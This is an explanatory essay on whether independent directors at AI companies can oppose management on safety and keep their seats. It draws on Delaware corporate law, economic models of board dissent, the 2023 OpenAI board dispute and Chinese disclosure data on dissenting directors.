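# Whether independent directors can dissent on AI safety and stay on the board

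## What independent directors do and how they can dissent

A board of directors is the small group with final authority over a company's business. Some directors are also executives who run the company day to day. An independent director is not an executive and has no material financial tie to the company or its managers. Listed companies have had independent directors for decades, mainly to oversee financial matters such as the accounts, executives' pay, and deals in which managers stand to gain.

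Some companies that build artificial intelligence give outside directors a second job, which is to put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict. A safety director is an independent director whom the company chose or assigned to focus on the dangers of its AI systems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both have some version of this arrangement. Whether it works is unclear. A director who opposes management may lose the seat, or keep it and change nothing, and most of the statistics on what happens to such directors come from ordinary companies where the dispute was about money.

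### What a board decides and who picks its members

Much of the relevant law comes from Delaware, where OpenAI's operating company, Anthropic and most large American corporations are incorporated. Under the state's *General Corporation Law*, the board either manages the company's business or directs the people who do. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the board's duties in more detail in its principles of corporate governance. A board guides strategy, reviews budgets and large investments, oversees risk, and selects the chief executive and replaces them when necessary. Releasing a particular product is not on the list. A launch comes before the board if management brings it there or if the board has reserved that kind of decision for itself.

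Under Delaware's default rule, a board can approve a proposal if more than half of its directors attend and more than half of those attending vote for it, though a company's charter or bylaws may require more. On a board of seven with everyone present, four directors can pass a proposal even if the other three object.

Shareholders elect the directors, but usually from a list with one name per seat, so whoever draws up the list has much influence over who is elected. The NYSE, New York's main stock exchange, requires listed companies to have a nominating committee made up only of independent directors. The FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* calls for directors to be re-elected every year, and British listed companies must follow the code or explain why they haven't. A Delaware company may divide its board into up to three classes and elect one class a year, so that each director serves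 for up to three years.

Boards appear to use these powers less than the statute allows. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) draws on the minutes of 402 board and committee meetings, covering a year at each of eleven Israeli companies in which the state owned all or about half of the shares. Management gave the board more than one option in about 1% of decisions. About 60% of items were updates, on which directors did not vote. When directors did vote, they rejected the chief executive's proposal, in whole or in part, about 2.5% of the time. At one company that needed a new strategic partner, the chief executive chose the partner, told the board in an update, and two meetings later asked it to approve the legal documents.

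Still, in 63% of meetings the boards asked for more information, took initiative or departed from the chief executive's position at least once. Ministers appointed these directors, and none of the companies built AI, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The finding that boards defer to chief executives probably applies more widely, since Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach cite interview studies of large listed companies that found much the same.

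### Independence on paper and independence of judgement

The argument for independent directors is that executives have conflicts of interest. Executives are poor judges of their own performance and pay, or of a takeover that would cost them their jobs. The OECD lists pay, succession and takeovers among the matters where independent directors can contribute most. A product launch under commercial pressure creates a similar conflict, because the people who promised the product to customers also judge whether it is ready.

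Stock exchanges judge directors' independence by their ties to the company. The NYSE requires most of the board to be independent, and the board must determine that each independent director has no material relationship with the company. Anyone who worked for the company in the past three years is automatically disqualified, as is anyone who received more than $120,000 from it, excluding directors' fees, in any twelve months of that period. Owning shares, even a great many, does not by itself disqualify a director, because the exchange is concerned with independence from management. The FRC code is broader and treats serving more than nine years on the board, or representing a significant shareholder, as likely to impair independence.

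Anyone with the documents can check whether a director has disqualifying ties. Independence of judgement, the willingness to form one's own view and hold to it when the chief executive objects, is much harder to assess. A director may pass every test and still admire the founder, lack the technical knowledge to argue, or want another term. The OECD acknowledges this when it suggests supplementing the list of disqualifying ties with examples of qualities that make real independence more likely.

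In the board minutes that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read, for example, directors at two companies wanted deep cuts in the annual budget. At one company, they insisted and sent the chief executive back to write a new budget. At the other, the chief executive, who by law had no seat on the board, said he regarded their intervention as close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved his original budget.

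### Whom the directors answer to

A hypothetical AI company has seven directors, the chief executive and six outsiders. Management wants to launch a new model in three weeks. Weller, the board's safety director, has learned that the company's testers have not finished checking whether the model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and she thinks the launch should wait. The arguments she may properly make depend on the kind of organisation the board governs.

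At an ordinary listed company, Weller answers to the shareholders. Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only to the extent that this advances the shareholders' financial interests, as the law firm Cooley noted in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). So she has to put her objection in terms of lawsuits, regulators and lost customers. Often she can, since a catastrophe is bad for the shares, but her case is weak where the harm would fall mainly on people with no tie to the company. The shareholders also decide whether she returns. At some companies, a controlling shareholder has enough votes to elect and remove most directors alone, so a single person or firm can decide whether she stays. The NYSE does not require companies with a majority owner to have a mostly independent board or an independent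 nominating committee. Research described on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) found that letting companies opt out in this way lowered the quality of boards, and that the independent directors accounted for the decline.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both PBCs. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to. On a PBC's board, Weller can cite danger to the public as a reason in itself. But under the PBC chapter of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, directors owe no duty to the people the public purpose is supposed to benefit, and only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares (or, at a listed company,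 $2 million worth if that is less) may sue to enforce the balancing requirement.

Such a suit would be hard to win. A PBC director meets the duty if her decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes how a judge applied that test in July 2026 and dismissed claims against directors who had negotiated a financing that could raise the investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The same protection covers Weller's vote against the launch and her colleagues' votes for it. Shareholders still elect a PBC's directors, unless the charter lets another body fill some seats, as Anthropic's does.

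A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors answer to its stated purpose, which normally only a state attorney general can enforce. At many nonprofits the sitting directors choose their own successors, a practice that Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, associate with hospital boards. On such a board, like the one that oversees OpenAI's operating company, Weller need not mention returns, and no investor can vote her off. But the colleagues she votes against decide whether she gets another term. Voting works much as it does in a company. Under Vermont law, for example, nonprofit boards act by a majority of the directors present.

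### From a question to the removal of a chief executive

Dissent means a director's recorded or public opposition to a proposal or policy of management or the board majority. It usually starts with something milder. Weller can ask at the meeting what the unfinished tests cover, then demand the raw results, an hour with the head of testing, or an outside expert's opinion. A single director can do both, but management controls the answer. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach caution that directors did not necessarily get everything they asked for.

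A request can also delay a decision if other directors support it. Two of the Israeli boards voted on costly early-retirement plans. One heard a total figure, without the assumptions behind it, and approved the plan almost at once. The other asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire to replace them, and approved the plan only at the next meeting, after it had the answers. With the launch three weeks away, a delay of one meeting might be enough for Weller.

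If the answers do not satisfy her, she can abstain or vote against the launch on her own, but neither stops it if four colleagues vote for it. She has one small procedural power to force the others to meet and hear her. Under the Delaware Code, a board can normally act without a meeting only if every member consents, so Weller can refuse to sign.

Under *Director presence assent to action taken*, a section of South Dakota's company law, a director who attends a meeting counts as agreeing with what the board does there, even if she says nothing. To avoid this, Weller must object to the meeting at its start, have her dissent or abstention recorded in the minutes, or give written notice of it by the end of the meeting or immediately afterwards. If she votes yes, she loses the right to dissent. Vermont law applies the same rule to nonprofits. Recorded opposition is rare. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach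 found that 3.3% of decisions were not unanimous, and that directors who had argued the minority case in discussion often voted with the majority anyway. Counting "no" votes therefore misses much of the disagreement on a board.

Weller could also dissent publicly, without any allies, by publishing an article that calls the launch premature. But she must keep the board's confidential information to herself, so she could not print the test results that would persuade a reader. According to Hughes Hubbard's *If You Have Someone Else’s Stuff, You’ve Gotta Give It Back* (2024), a law firm's summary of a January 2024 Delaware ruling, directors may share such information only in limited cases, even with the shareholder who nominated them.

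The last thing she can do alone is resign and give her reasons. Under the Delaware Code, a director can resign at any time by written notice. Under the FRC code, a departing non-executive with unresolved concerns should set them out in a statement to the chair, for circulation to the board, which informs her colleagues but not the public. Roy Disney went further after he left the board of the Walt Disney Company on 30 November 2003. His associate Stanley Gold left the next day, and the Delaware courts recounted in a later case that the two then campaigned for shareholders to vote against re-electing Michael Eisner, the chief executive, and three other directors. Resigning would free Weller to campaign in the same way, but she would lose her vote, and there would be one fewer opponent on the board when the next model comes up.

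Removing the chief executive is the strongest step Weller can take, and the only one she cannot take alone. If all seven directors are present, she needs three others to vote with her. She would then be opposing management with a majority of the board. Boards use this power more often than public announcements suggest. Of the eleven companies that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied, four had replaced or were replacing their chief executive, and in at least two cases the board had forced a departure that could have appeared voluntary.

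### Four ways of not staying on the board

Suppose Weller votes against the launch, loses six to one, and the other directors now want her gone. The bluntest method is removal, which ends a director's term early by a vote of whoever holds that power, normally the shareholders in a Delaware company. An investor with most of the votes could do it within weeks. A quieter method is non-renewal, which means letting a director's term run out without nominating the person again. In the spring, the nominating committee puts forward somebody else in Weller's place. Nobody has to give a reason, and an outsider can hardly tell the decision from ordinary turnover.

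She may also resign under pressure. The chair tells her privately that she has lost the board's confidence, and the company announces that she is leaving to concentrate on other commitments. Her departure then looks voluntary in any public record, as the forced exits of the Israeli chief executives could.

In the fourth case, Weller stays on the board but loses her say in launch decisions. The Delaware Code lets a board create committees, choose their members and delegate most of its powers to them, so the majority could give launch decisions to a three-member committee that excludes her. Management could also make the decision itself and report the launch to the full board as an update. Weller would still attend meetings, collect her fee and appear in the annual report as an independent director.

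Staying on the board is therefore a poor measure of success. A director who has served six years may have opposed launches and sometimes won, opposed them while colleagues made the decisions without her, or never opposed anything, which is the easiest way to stay. A fair test must start with directors who did dissent, then check whether they still received board papers, kept their seats on important committees, and changed any decisions. A director can also succeed and still lose her seat, as Weller would if she were removed for delaying the launch until the tests were finished.

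## Four answers to whether safety dissent on a board can last

Economists, sociologists, lawyers and former directors have given four answers to whether someone in Weller's position can object and stay on the board. The most pessimistic is that dissenters lose their seats or learn to keep quiet. A more hopeful answer is that dissent earns a reputation worth more than the seat. People who favour trusts and nonprofit parents for AI companies think a dissenter's survival depends on who appoints the director. Two former OpenAI directors concluded that self-governance cannot be relied on to withstand commercial pressure, and that governments therefore have to step in. Most of the theory is about boards judging whether a chief executive makes money, so it has to be adapted somewhat before it applies to a dispute about a dangerous model.

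### Dissenters lose their seats or learn silence

On this view, the problem starts with executives' large say in who joins the board, which makes directors depend on the people they monitor. A seat brings money, prestige and contacts, so directors want to keep it. A single vote seldom changes the outcome. A director who expects to lose would therefore give up something she values by dissenting and get nothing for it, so the sensible choice is to vote yes.

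Warther (1998), in *Board effectiveness and board dissent*, turned this reasoning into a model. A board made up of the chief executive and two outside directors must decide whether to keep the chief executive. Each outsider privately forms a good or bad impression of him, which may be mistaken, and then the board votes. The chief executive always votes for himself, so firing him takes both outsiders. If both vote against him, he is fired and cannot retaliate, but if only one does, he stays and can remove that director from the board.

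An outsider with a bad impression of the chief executive is sure to keep her seat if she votes for him. If she votes against him, whether she keeps it depends on the vote of her colleague, who is reasoning in the same way. To risk voting against him, she has to believe that her colleague shares her impression and will act on it. When either of them doubts this, both vote to keep him, and the board unanimously backs a chief executive whom neither outsider trusts. Unanimous votes are therefore weak evidence that directors agree, which fits the Israeli board minutes.

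Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu (2012), in *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover*, extended the idea to boards of any size and added a discussion before the vote. A director in their model loses an amount *q* if the company ends up with a bad chief executive, mainly because her shares fall in value. She loses *c* if she opposes a chief executive who survives. Even speaking against him in the discussion is risky, since there is a probability *ρ* (rho) that he finds out who did. A director with a bad impression speaks and votes honestly only if

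*ρc/q* ≤ *D* × *M*/(1 − *M*).

*M* is the probability that most of the board has a bad impression of the chief executive, given that she does, and *D* is how much more likely he is to be bad than a replacement. If *M* is 0.6 and *D* is 0.2, both invented figures, the right-hand side is 0.3. She then stays honest only if the loss she expects from speaking up is less than 30% of what she would lose under a bad chief executive. Above that limit, every director praises him and votes to keep him, even if most privately think he should go.

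Public information can discourage dissent. When a company's published results are good, a director with private doubts expects her colleagues to side with the chief executive, so she is more likely to keep quiet than if there were no results. Bad results have the opposite effect. When Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu add a second vote to their model, held after the damage has become public, some boards wait for that vote. At AI companies, revenue and user numbers are easy to see, while evidence of danger is mostly in internal tests, so the model implies that Weller's colleagues would be most timid when the company is growing fastest. Waiting for visible damage would also do more harm if the damage could be an epidemic than if it were a fall in the share price.

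Two other parts of the model change when the dispute is about safety. Shares give a director a reason to get rid of an incompetent chief executive, but a director who owns shares would also gain by approving a launch that makes money while endangering strangers. A director who helps to fire the chief executive no longer has to fear him, but if Weller wins the vote to delay the launch, the chief executive will still be in charge. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu think their logic also covers votes on ordinary proposals, provided that the chief executive punishes dissenters less when the majority sided with them, which depends partly on his temperament.

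There is some evidence that directors feel these pressures. *Communication and Decision-Making in Corporate Boards* (Malenko, 2010) cites a 1989 survey in which 49% of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority stand. One of their main reasons was fear of looking incompetent or uninformed in front of their peers. That fear is probably stronger when the subject is machine learning and the executives are experts in it. The paper also describes an outside director who criticised the manager's press releases at a board meeting and was then left off the company's proxy statement, the document that lists candidates for election. Both the survey and the incident date from a time when chief executives often chose directors more or less openly, before the NYSE required independent nominating committees.

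Boards can also punish dissent without removing the dissenter, so a count of lost seats would miss some of the punishment. James Westphal and Poonam Khanna surveyed directors of large American companies for *Keeping Directors in Line* (2003). Some had taken part in reforms that reduced a chief executive's power, such as separating the jobs of chair and chief executive or setting up an independent nominating committee. These directors reported that colleagues on their other boards left them out of informal meetings, asked for their views less often, and gossiped in front of them about people they did not know. Directors who had been treated this way were less likely to back similar reforms afterwards.

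Shunning of this kind depends on a community, and the one Westphal and Khanna studied has since loosened. Chu and Davis (2016) found that in the 2000s companies stopped favouring well-connected directors, and the "inner circle" of people who sat on many large boards disappeared. Even in the old circle, some members could favour reform. Westphal and Zajac argued in *Defections from the Inner Circle* that chief executives who sit on other companies' boards usually protect their fellow chief executives, but may push for tighter control once their own boards have imposed it on them. The founders, investors and researchers around the leading AI companies form a small circle of their own, but it is still unclear whether it punishes awkward directors in the same way.

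Malenko has a more basic objection, that fear of standing alone can make directors work harder to persuade each other. If voting no alone were easy for Weller, she might do only that. Because losing six to one would hurt, she has a reason to spend the weekend with the test results and call her colleagues before the meeting. If she convinces three of them, she does more good than she would by voting no alone. This is why some reluctance to disagree improves the board's decisions in Malenko's model.

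The effect depends on the reluctance being mild and on directors being able to talk easily, and sometimes neither is true. Malenko notes that Enron's directors had very little contact outside meetings before the company collapsed. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's *ρ* is another problem, because a colleague whom Weller calls on Saturday may tell the chief executive the next day. The case for pessimism is therefore strongest when a director has no safe way to find out what the others think.

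### Dissent can earn more than it costs

Fama and Jensen (1983) gave the classic reply to the pessimists in *Separation of Ownership and Control*. They divide any large decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and checking the results. They argue that organisations that spend other people's money survive partly because they keep approval and checking apart from proposing and carrying out. In a company, managers propose and carry out decisions, while the board approves them and checks the results.

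This works only if outside directors don't side with the managers. Fama and Jensen think they won't, because most have careers elsewhere, often as senior managers of other organisations, and what they can earn there depends on their reputation for judgement, which a directorship lets them display. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, by Jiang, Wan and Zhao, quotes a passage in which Fama and Jensen add that the display is credible when the company pays its outside directors little. A director who depended on the fee would have a reason to keep the seat, and onlookers would trust her approval less. For someone like Weller, with a university post and a modest fee, losing a seat in a good cause might demonstrate good judgement at little financial cost.

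But a reputation for toughness is useful only if someone wants to hire a tough director. Levit and Malenko (2014), in *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance*, point out that a director can build a reputation as a friend of shareholders or as a friend of management, and that different boards want different reputations. In their model of two companies, each director votes on whether to shift power from the manager to the shareholders, for example by taking the chair away from the chief executive. Outsiders see the result but not the individual votes, and only the director knows which side she favors. Afterwards, a company may lose a director by chance, such as to illness or another job, and look for a replacement on the other company's board. It wants someone friendly to shareholders if shareholders control it, and someone who will leave the manager alone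 if he does.

Whether a director gains more by being tough or agreeable therefore depends on what directors at the other company have done. Where most boards are strong, tough directors are invited onto more boards, so directors act tough and boards get stronger. Where most are weak, directors who want another seat act agreeable, and boards get weaker still. If directors care enough about their next seat, both situations can sustain themselves, so two otherwise similar countries or industries can end up with boards of very different strength. Transparency in the boardroom may also do harm. In Levit and Malenko's model, it improves strong systems but makes directors in weak ones more careful to be seen siding with management.

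Lel and Miller (2015) found the predicted split across countries. Where investors had strong legal protection, a reputation for being friendly to shareholders helped directors win more seats, and those appointments raised the companies' value. Where protection was weak, the same reputation led them to lose seats. Jiang and colleagues found in Chinese voting records that dissenters tended to gain seats at other companies.

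A dissenter may still lose her seat. Levit and Malenko assume that directors face no penalty for voting against management, and acknowledge that a penalty would weaken the incentive to do it. Jiang and colleagues list discomfort, a lower chance of reappointment and sometimes early loss of the seat among the drawbacks of dissent. They also cite Kaplan and Reishus's argument that boards retain directors largely for loyalty but appoint new ones largely for reputation. If so, the same no vote can end one directorship and lead to another, which is a decent outcome for the director but leaves the first company without its dissenter.

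Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so safety directors have few comparable seats to move to, and one or two boards could determine which reputation helps a director get another seat. Weller's next post might instead be at a university, a foundation or a government agency, where a record of standing up to an AI company could be an asset whatever the other AI companies think. But Levit and Malenko show that when a reputation for toughness becomes valuable enough, even directors who favour management take visible steps to look tough, and nobody can tell them apart from directors who really are tough. If AI companies gain credibility from having safety directors, some people may cultivate the reputation without ever intending to block a launch.

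### It depends on who appoints and removes the director

In both arguments so far, management or investors decide who stays on the board. Supporters of special ownership structures want to change that. They argue that directors defer because the people they would offend control their seats, and that the main penalty for opposing a launch disappears if someone with no stake in it appoints and removes directors. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's mathematical model supports this reasoning. When the penalty for dissent is set to zero, directors report their impressions honestly and vote on them, and the board makes full use of what its members know.

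Companies have several ways to move this power. A nonprofit parent can own or control the operating company and choose its directors. OpenAI did this when it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and left the nonprofit in charge. According to Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, the purpose was to protect the company's ability to stick to its mission of making sure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. A company can also issue a special class of shares that carries the right to elect certain directors and little or no claim on profits. Under the Delaware Code, only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. This protects a founder who holds the shares, but if a trust holds them, as at Anthropic, it protects directors chosen by people who are not supposed to gain from the company's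 success.

For the structure to help Weller, the body that appoints her must put safety ahead of revenue when the two conflict. It must also know enough to tell a sound objection from a bad one, which is difficult if all its information comes from management. And it must keep its power after the next large investment, when new investors may ask for changes. A trust that fails any of these conditions could leave her as exposed to losing her seat as before, though a different body would be ending her term. No appointing body can stop her colleagues from leaving her out of conversations.

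Critics also ask who oversees the body that appoints the directors. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas objected in IAI's *We need to democratize AI* that a company and everyone its products affect had been at the mercy of four people who gave only the vaguest explanation. Shareholders are at least a check on directors who are wrong or foolish. If directors answer to nobody, their bad judgment can go uncorrected for years. A supporter of trusts could reply that this is a stronger reason to make protected directors explain themselves and serve limited terms than to give their seats back to investors, who have no particular claim to represent the people at risk.

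Secure seats can also make a board worse at deciding. In one survey, 67% of directors said their boards had been unable to decide some issues, and 30% had seen a dispute that threatened the company's survival. Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino (2019), who cite these figures, explain that directors may reject a change they would welcome today because they fear their opponents will stop them from reversing it later. This fear matters more the longer directors expect to stay. Letting the chief executive and sitting directors choose some of the new directors can help, but the designers of trusts recommend roughly the opposite.

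For safety, though, the harm from deadlock depends on whether a launch needs the board's approval. If it does, a split board delays the launch, and Weller gets her extra weeks. If management may launch unless the board stops it, a split board lets the launch go ahead. If a company protects its safety directors without settling which rule applies, they may be able to argue against a launch but not delay it.

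### The board gives way to outside pressure

No investor could remove Helen Toner or Tasha McCauley from OpenAI's nonprofit board, but they came to doubt that this was enough. McCauley joined the board in 2018 and Toner in 2021. Both write that they were at first cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's self-governance could be a model for others. In May 2024, six months after they left, they argued in *The Economist* that it could not.

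They argue that because AI has enormous potential for good and harm, nobody should assume that profit incentives will always align with the public interest. If any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely and ethically, they say, it was OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and had an explicit mission and a board mandated to uphold it whatever happened to the investors. In their judgement, the arrangement failed. They conclude that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments must begin building effective regulation now.

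OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. According to OODA Loop, he returned within days, after more than 90% of the staff had threatened to quit, and most of the directors were replaced. A board may have the legal right to make a decision and still be unable to carry it out, because it needs staff who can leave and investors who can stop funding the company. Competition adds to the pressure. If Weller's company waits six weeks and a rival launches a similar model in two, Weller's company will lose customers and the delay may do little to protect the public. A law requiring both companies to finish their tests would remove that excuse for not waiting.

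Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after the crisis, disputed the premise in the same magazine. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reports that they cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which rejected the idea that any safety concern had made Altman's replacement necessary. If the dispute was about trust between a board and its chief executive, it is a poor test of whether a board can hold firm over safety. Staff who fought a barely explained dismissal might have accepted a delay backed by alarming test results.

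That objection limits the lesson but doesn't refute it. The staff's threat to leave would have been just as powerful whatever the directors' motives, and investors would have at least as much reason to intervene in a dispute over a profitable launch. But the objection does show how much Toner and McCauley's argument depends on one case. Even if OpenAI's structure was the most promising available, it may have had faults that another company could avoid, such as a board that didn't explain its reasons.

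Landemore and Tasioulas, who share the distrust of company boards, also call state regulation sluggish, and a law passed this year may not cover the dangers of next year's models. But regulation can support directors rather than replace them. Toner later called for outside auditors, so that AI companies would not be "grading their own homework", and for systems to report incidents, both of which would help a dissenting director. An auditor's findings would give Weller evidence that management had not selected. If the law required the company to finish the tests, she could tell her colleagues that the launch was unlawful, which is a much easier argument to win than that it was unwise.

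### Weller's choice in invented numbers

The figures below, all invented, make the disagreement easier to follow. Weller is deciding whether to oppose the launch, which is three weeks away. She is the only director who knows about the unfinished tests, so nobody else will object if she says nothing. She needs three colleagues to join her.

She values her seat at 100 points and a successful delay at 60. She thinks there is a 20% chance that enough colleagues will join her. If they don't, she expects a 50% chance of losing the seat. Whatever happens, she expects opposition to improve her reputation by an amount she values at 10. Staying silent counts as zero. The value of opposing the launch is then

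(0.2 × 60) − (0.8 × 0.5 × 100) + 10 = 12 − 40 + 10 = −18.

So she keeps quiet, although she thinks the launch is a mistake. Each row of the table changes her terms, starting from the same figures. The last row also keeps the safer seat from the row about the trust.

| What changes | Sum | Result | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 − 40 + 10 | −18 | Silence |
| Private talks raise the chance that colleagues join to 40% | 24 − 30 + 10 | +4 | Dissent |
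| A trust controls her seat, so the risk of losing it after a defeat falls to 20% | 12 − 16 + 10 | +6 | Dissent |
| Other boards want tough directors, so her reputation gains 30 | 12 − 40 + 30 | +2 | Dissent |
| Other boards want pliant directors, so her reputation loses 10 | 12 − 40 − 10 | −38 | Silence |
| Even a lost vote prompts a useful outside test, worth 25 to her | 12 − 40 + 10 + 20 | +2 | Dissent |
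| A trust controls her seat, but only one in four successful votes holds | 3 − 16 + 10 | −3 | Silence |

Several different reforms can therefore change Weller's choice, and some are easy to adopt. In this example, a private meeting of the outside directors before the vote helps nearly as much as a trust. The last row illustrates Toner and McCauley's worry. If pressure from staff and investors usually reverses the board's decisions, Weller may decide not to dissent even if her seat is protected.

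Whether the director speaks up also depends on how much she values a delay. On the original terms, she would speak up if a delay were worth more than 150 points to her, or one and a half times the value of her seat. A director who believes the model could help somebody start an epidemic may well value a delay more than that. An alternative to protecting directors is to choose people who care that much and have little use for the fee, but this is hard to verify in advance because every candidate will say she cares.

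The sums leave out later decisions. If Weller loses her seat over this launch, she cannot oppose a more dangerous one next year, so she may reasonably hold back. But the same reasoning may apply every year. An outsider cannot tell a director who is always saving her influence for a more important fight from one who has learned to stay silent, because they behave in exactly the same way.

### The facts on which the answers depend

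Much of the disagreement is about checkable facts. One is whether dissenters lose their seats more often than colleagues on the same board who voted yes. The comparison has to be within the same board because boards in trouble lose directors however they voted. If dissenters do leave more often but then find seats on other boards, the pessimists are right that dissent puts a director's seat at risk, though Fama and Jensen are right about the director's career.

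It also matters whether a dissenting vote has any effect when it loses. In Warther's model, it affects only the director who cast it. But a recorded objection could alert shareholders, lenders or regulators, or make management more careful with its next proposal. Jiang and colleagues describe dissent in China as working mainly in these ways, since it rarely stops a proposal. A safety objection would have to reach someone who can act on it, and a director's duty of confidentiality may prevent that.

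Another question is whether a board majority can enforce its decision against the chief executive, the staff and the investors. Companies often replace chief executives without a revolt, so the OpenAI case may be unusual. But the relevant cases are those where a board stopped something that most of the company wanted and stood to profit from, and these are much rarer.

Finally, it is unclear whether rules on tenure and information change how directors behave. People who favour trusts expect a director with a protected seat and her own access to test results to object more often and more effectively. Someone persuaded by Westphal and Khanna would expect these protections to help less, because colleagues can shun a director they cannot remove. To test this, researchers would need similar directors under different rules and a way to count the objections that changed a proposal before it came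 to a vote.

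## What happens to directors who vote against management

Researchers can't tell whether dissenters lose their seats without knowing how individual directors voted, and most countries let companies keep that secret. Kim and Oh (2017) point out in *Board Diversity and Director Dissent in Corporate Boards* that outsiders in the United States learn of a dispute only in extreme cases, such as when a director resigns over it or somebody sues. China and South Korea are exceptions. Since 2004, China's securities regulator has required listed companies to disclose any dissent by an independent director, including the director's name and opinion.

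Jiang and colleagues searched the annual reports of Chinese listed companies from 2004 to 2012 and found 859 proposals on which at least one independent director voted no or abstained. Such disputes arose at about 0.6% of board meetings, and about 5.9% of independent directors dissented at least once in the nine years. Roughly two-thirds of the proposals had only one dissenter. About 30% of the proposals concerned investments, mergers or restructuring. Another 16% concerned deals with related parties, such as guaranteeing an affiliate's bank loan, which a controlling shareholder can use to take money from other shareholders. No category of dispute concerned product safety.

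### Comparing directors who faced the same proposal

Counting how many dissenters later left would be misleading, because directors leave troubled boards regardless of how they voted. Well-run companies may recruit tougher directors and then give them little to oppose, and managers who expect objections may never bring a dubious proposal to the board.

Jiang and colleagues get round this by comparing directors who voted on the same proposal. In simplified form, their equation is

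*dissent* = *α* + *β* × *director's characteristics* + *error*,

where *α* takes a separate value for each proposal. Whatever the voters on a proposal have in common goes into *α*, including the company's finances, its owners, the year and the merits of the proposal. That leaves *β* to capture differences between the directors themselves, such as age or profession. The method cannot remove differences that nobody measured, such as courage. It also works only for proposals that split the independent directors, of which there were 721.

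The table gives the number by which each characteristic multiplies the odds of dissent, holding the others constant. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On the 721 proposals, directors dissented 34.1% of the time, which is odds of about 0.52. A characteristic that multiplies those odds by 0.79 lowers them to 0.41, and the chance of dissent to about 29%. Each profession is compared with a mixed group that includes consultants, engineers and retired people.

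| Characteristic of the director | Odds of dissent multiplied by |
|---|---|
| In a first term, not a second | 0.79 |
| Ten years older | 0.88 |
| Social tie to the chair, chief executive or owner | 0.70 |
| Chair or chief executive of another company | 0.34 |
| Former government official | 0.53 |
| University academic | 1.02 |
| Lawyer | 1.85 |
| Accountant | 2.29 |

The finding that matters most for board design is that independent directors in China dissent more when they cannot be reappointed. They may serve only two three-year terms at the same company, and a director in her second term was about five percentage points more likely to dissent than a first-term colleague looking at the same proposal. The gap remained when Jiang and colleagues controlled for industry experience, which had no significant effect. This suggests that second-term directors don't dissent more simply because they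 know more.

The effect disappears in a broader sample that includes boards without any dissent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that managers hold back bad proposals when directors are ready to object. If so, final-term directors have some influence that voting records don't show.

Directors who were better known, through newspaper coverage or seats on other boards, also dissented more. Zhang, Liu and Zhong argue that a director's position in the network that directors form by sitting on several boards affects both what she can find out and how much she wants a public reputation. Weller's university post would not by itself make her more likely to object, because academics, who held 37% of the independent seats in Jiang and colleagues' sample, dissented about as often as the comparison group.

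The results for lawyers and accountants are less certain. Ma and Khanna (2013), in *Independent Directors’ Dissent on Boards*, also used Chinese disclosures and found that neither group was significantly more active in dissenting. They did find more dissent among directors with foreign experience. Directors who objected usually gave mild, subjective reasons and rarely criticised management openly.

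### Losing one seat and gaining another

In Jiang and colleagues' sample, 10.7% of dissenters left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of other directors. Companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters and 55.6% of the others. Dissent therefore carried a risk, but most of the difference appeared at renewal, when outsiders would find it hardest to notice.

Jiang and colleagues compared directors on the same board and found that dissenters had roughly double the odds of leaving early. The estimate is based on only 53 boards and narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level. The dissenters did not give up seats at other companies any faster than their colleagues did, so they were not simply retiring from board work.

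Over the next three years, dissenters also gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues on the same board, or about one extra seat for every seven dissenters. Early departures and extra seats were both concentrated among little-known directors. For those with only one seat, dissent more than tripled the odds of leaving early but brought 0.19 extra seats elsewhere. For those who already had several, neither effect was statistically significant. These are averages, so the directors who lost seats may not be the ones who found new ones. Still, the results fit the argument that boards value loyalty when deciding whether to keep a director and reputation when hiring one.

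Other studies found worse outcomes for dissenters. According to Ma and Khanna's working paper, dissenters were significantly more likely to leave the market for directors altogether, at an estimated cost of more than 10% of their annual income. Jiang and colleagues report that Du, He and Rui found that directors disagreed openly to protect their reputations, even though this made them more likely to lose their current seat, a risk Ma and Khanna also found.

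A later study contradicts the finding about new seats. Du, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, examined the written opinions that independent directors in China must publish on important decisions. Of 10,142 opinions from 2005 to 2010, 138 contained an objection, a reservation or an abstention. Two years later, 45.7% of the directors who had objected still held the seat, compared with 58.4% of the others. They had also gained fewer new seats, an average of 0.095 each compared with 0.158.

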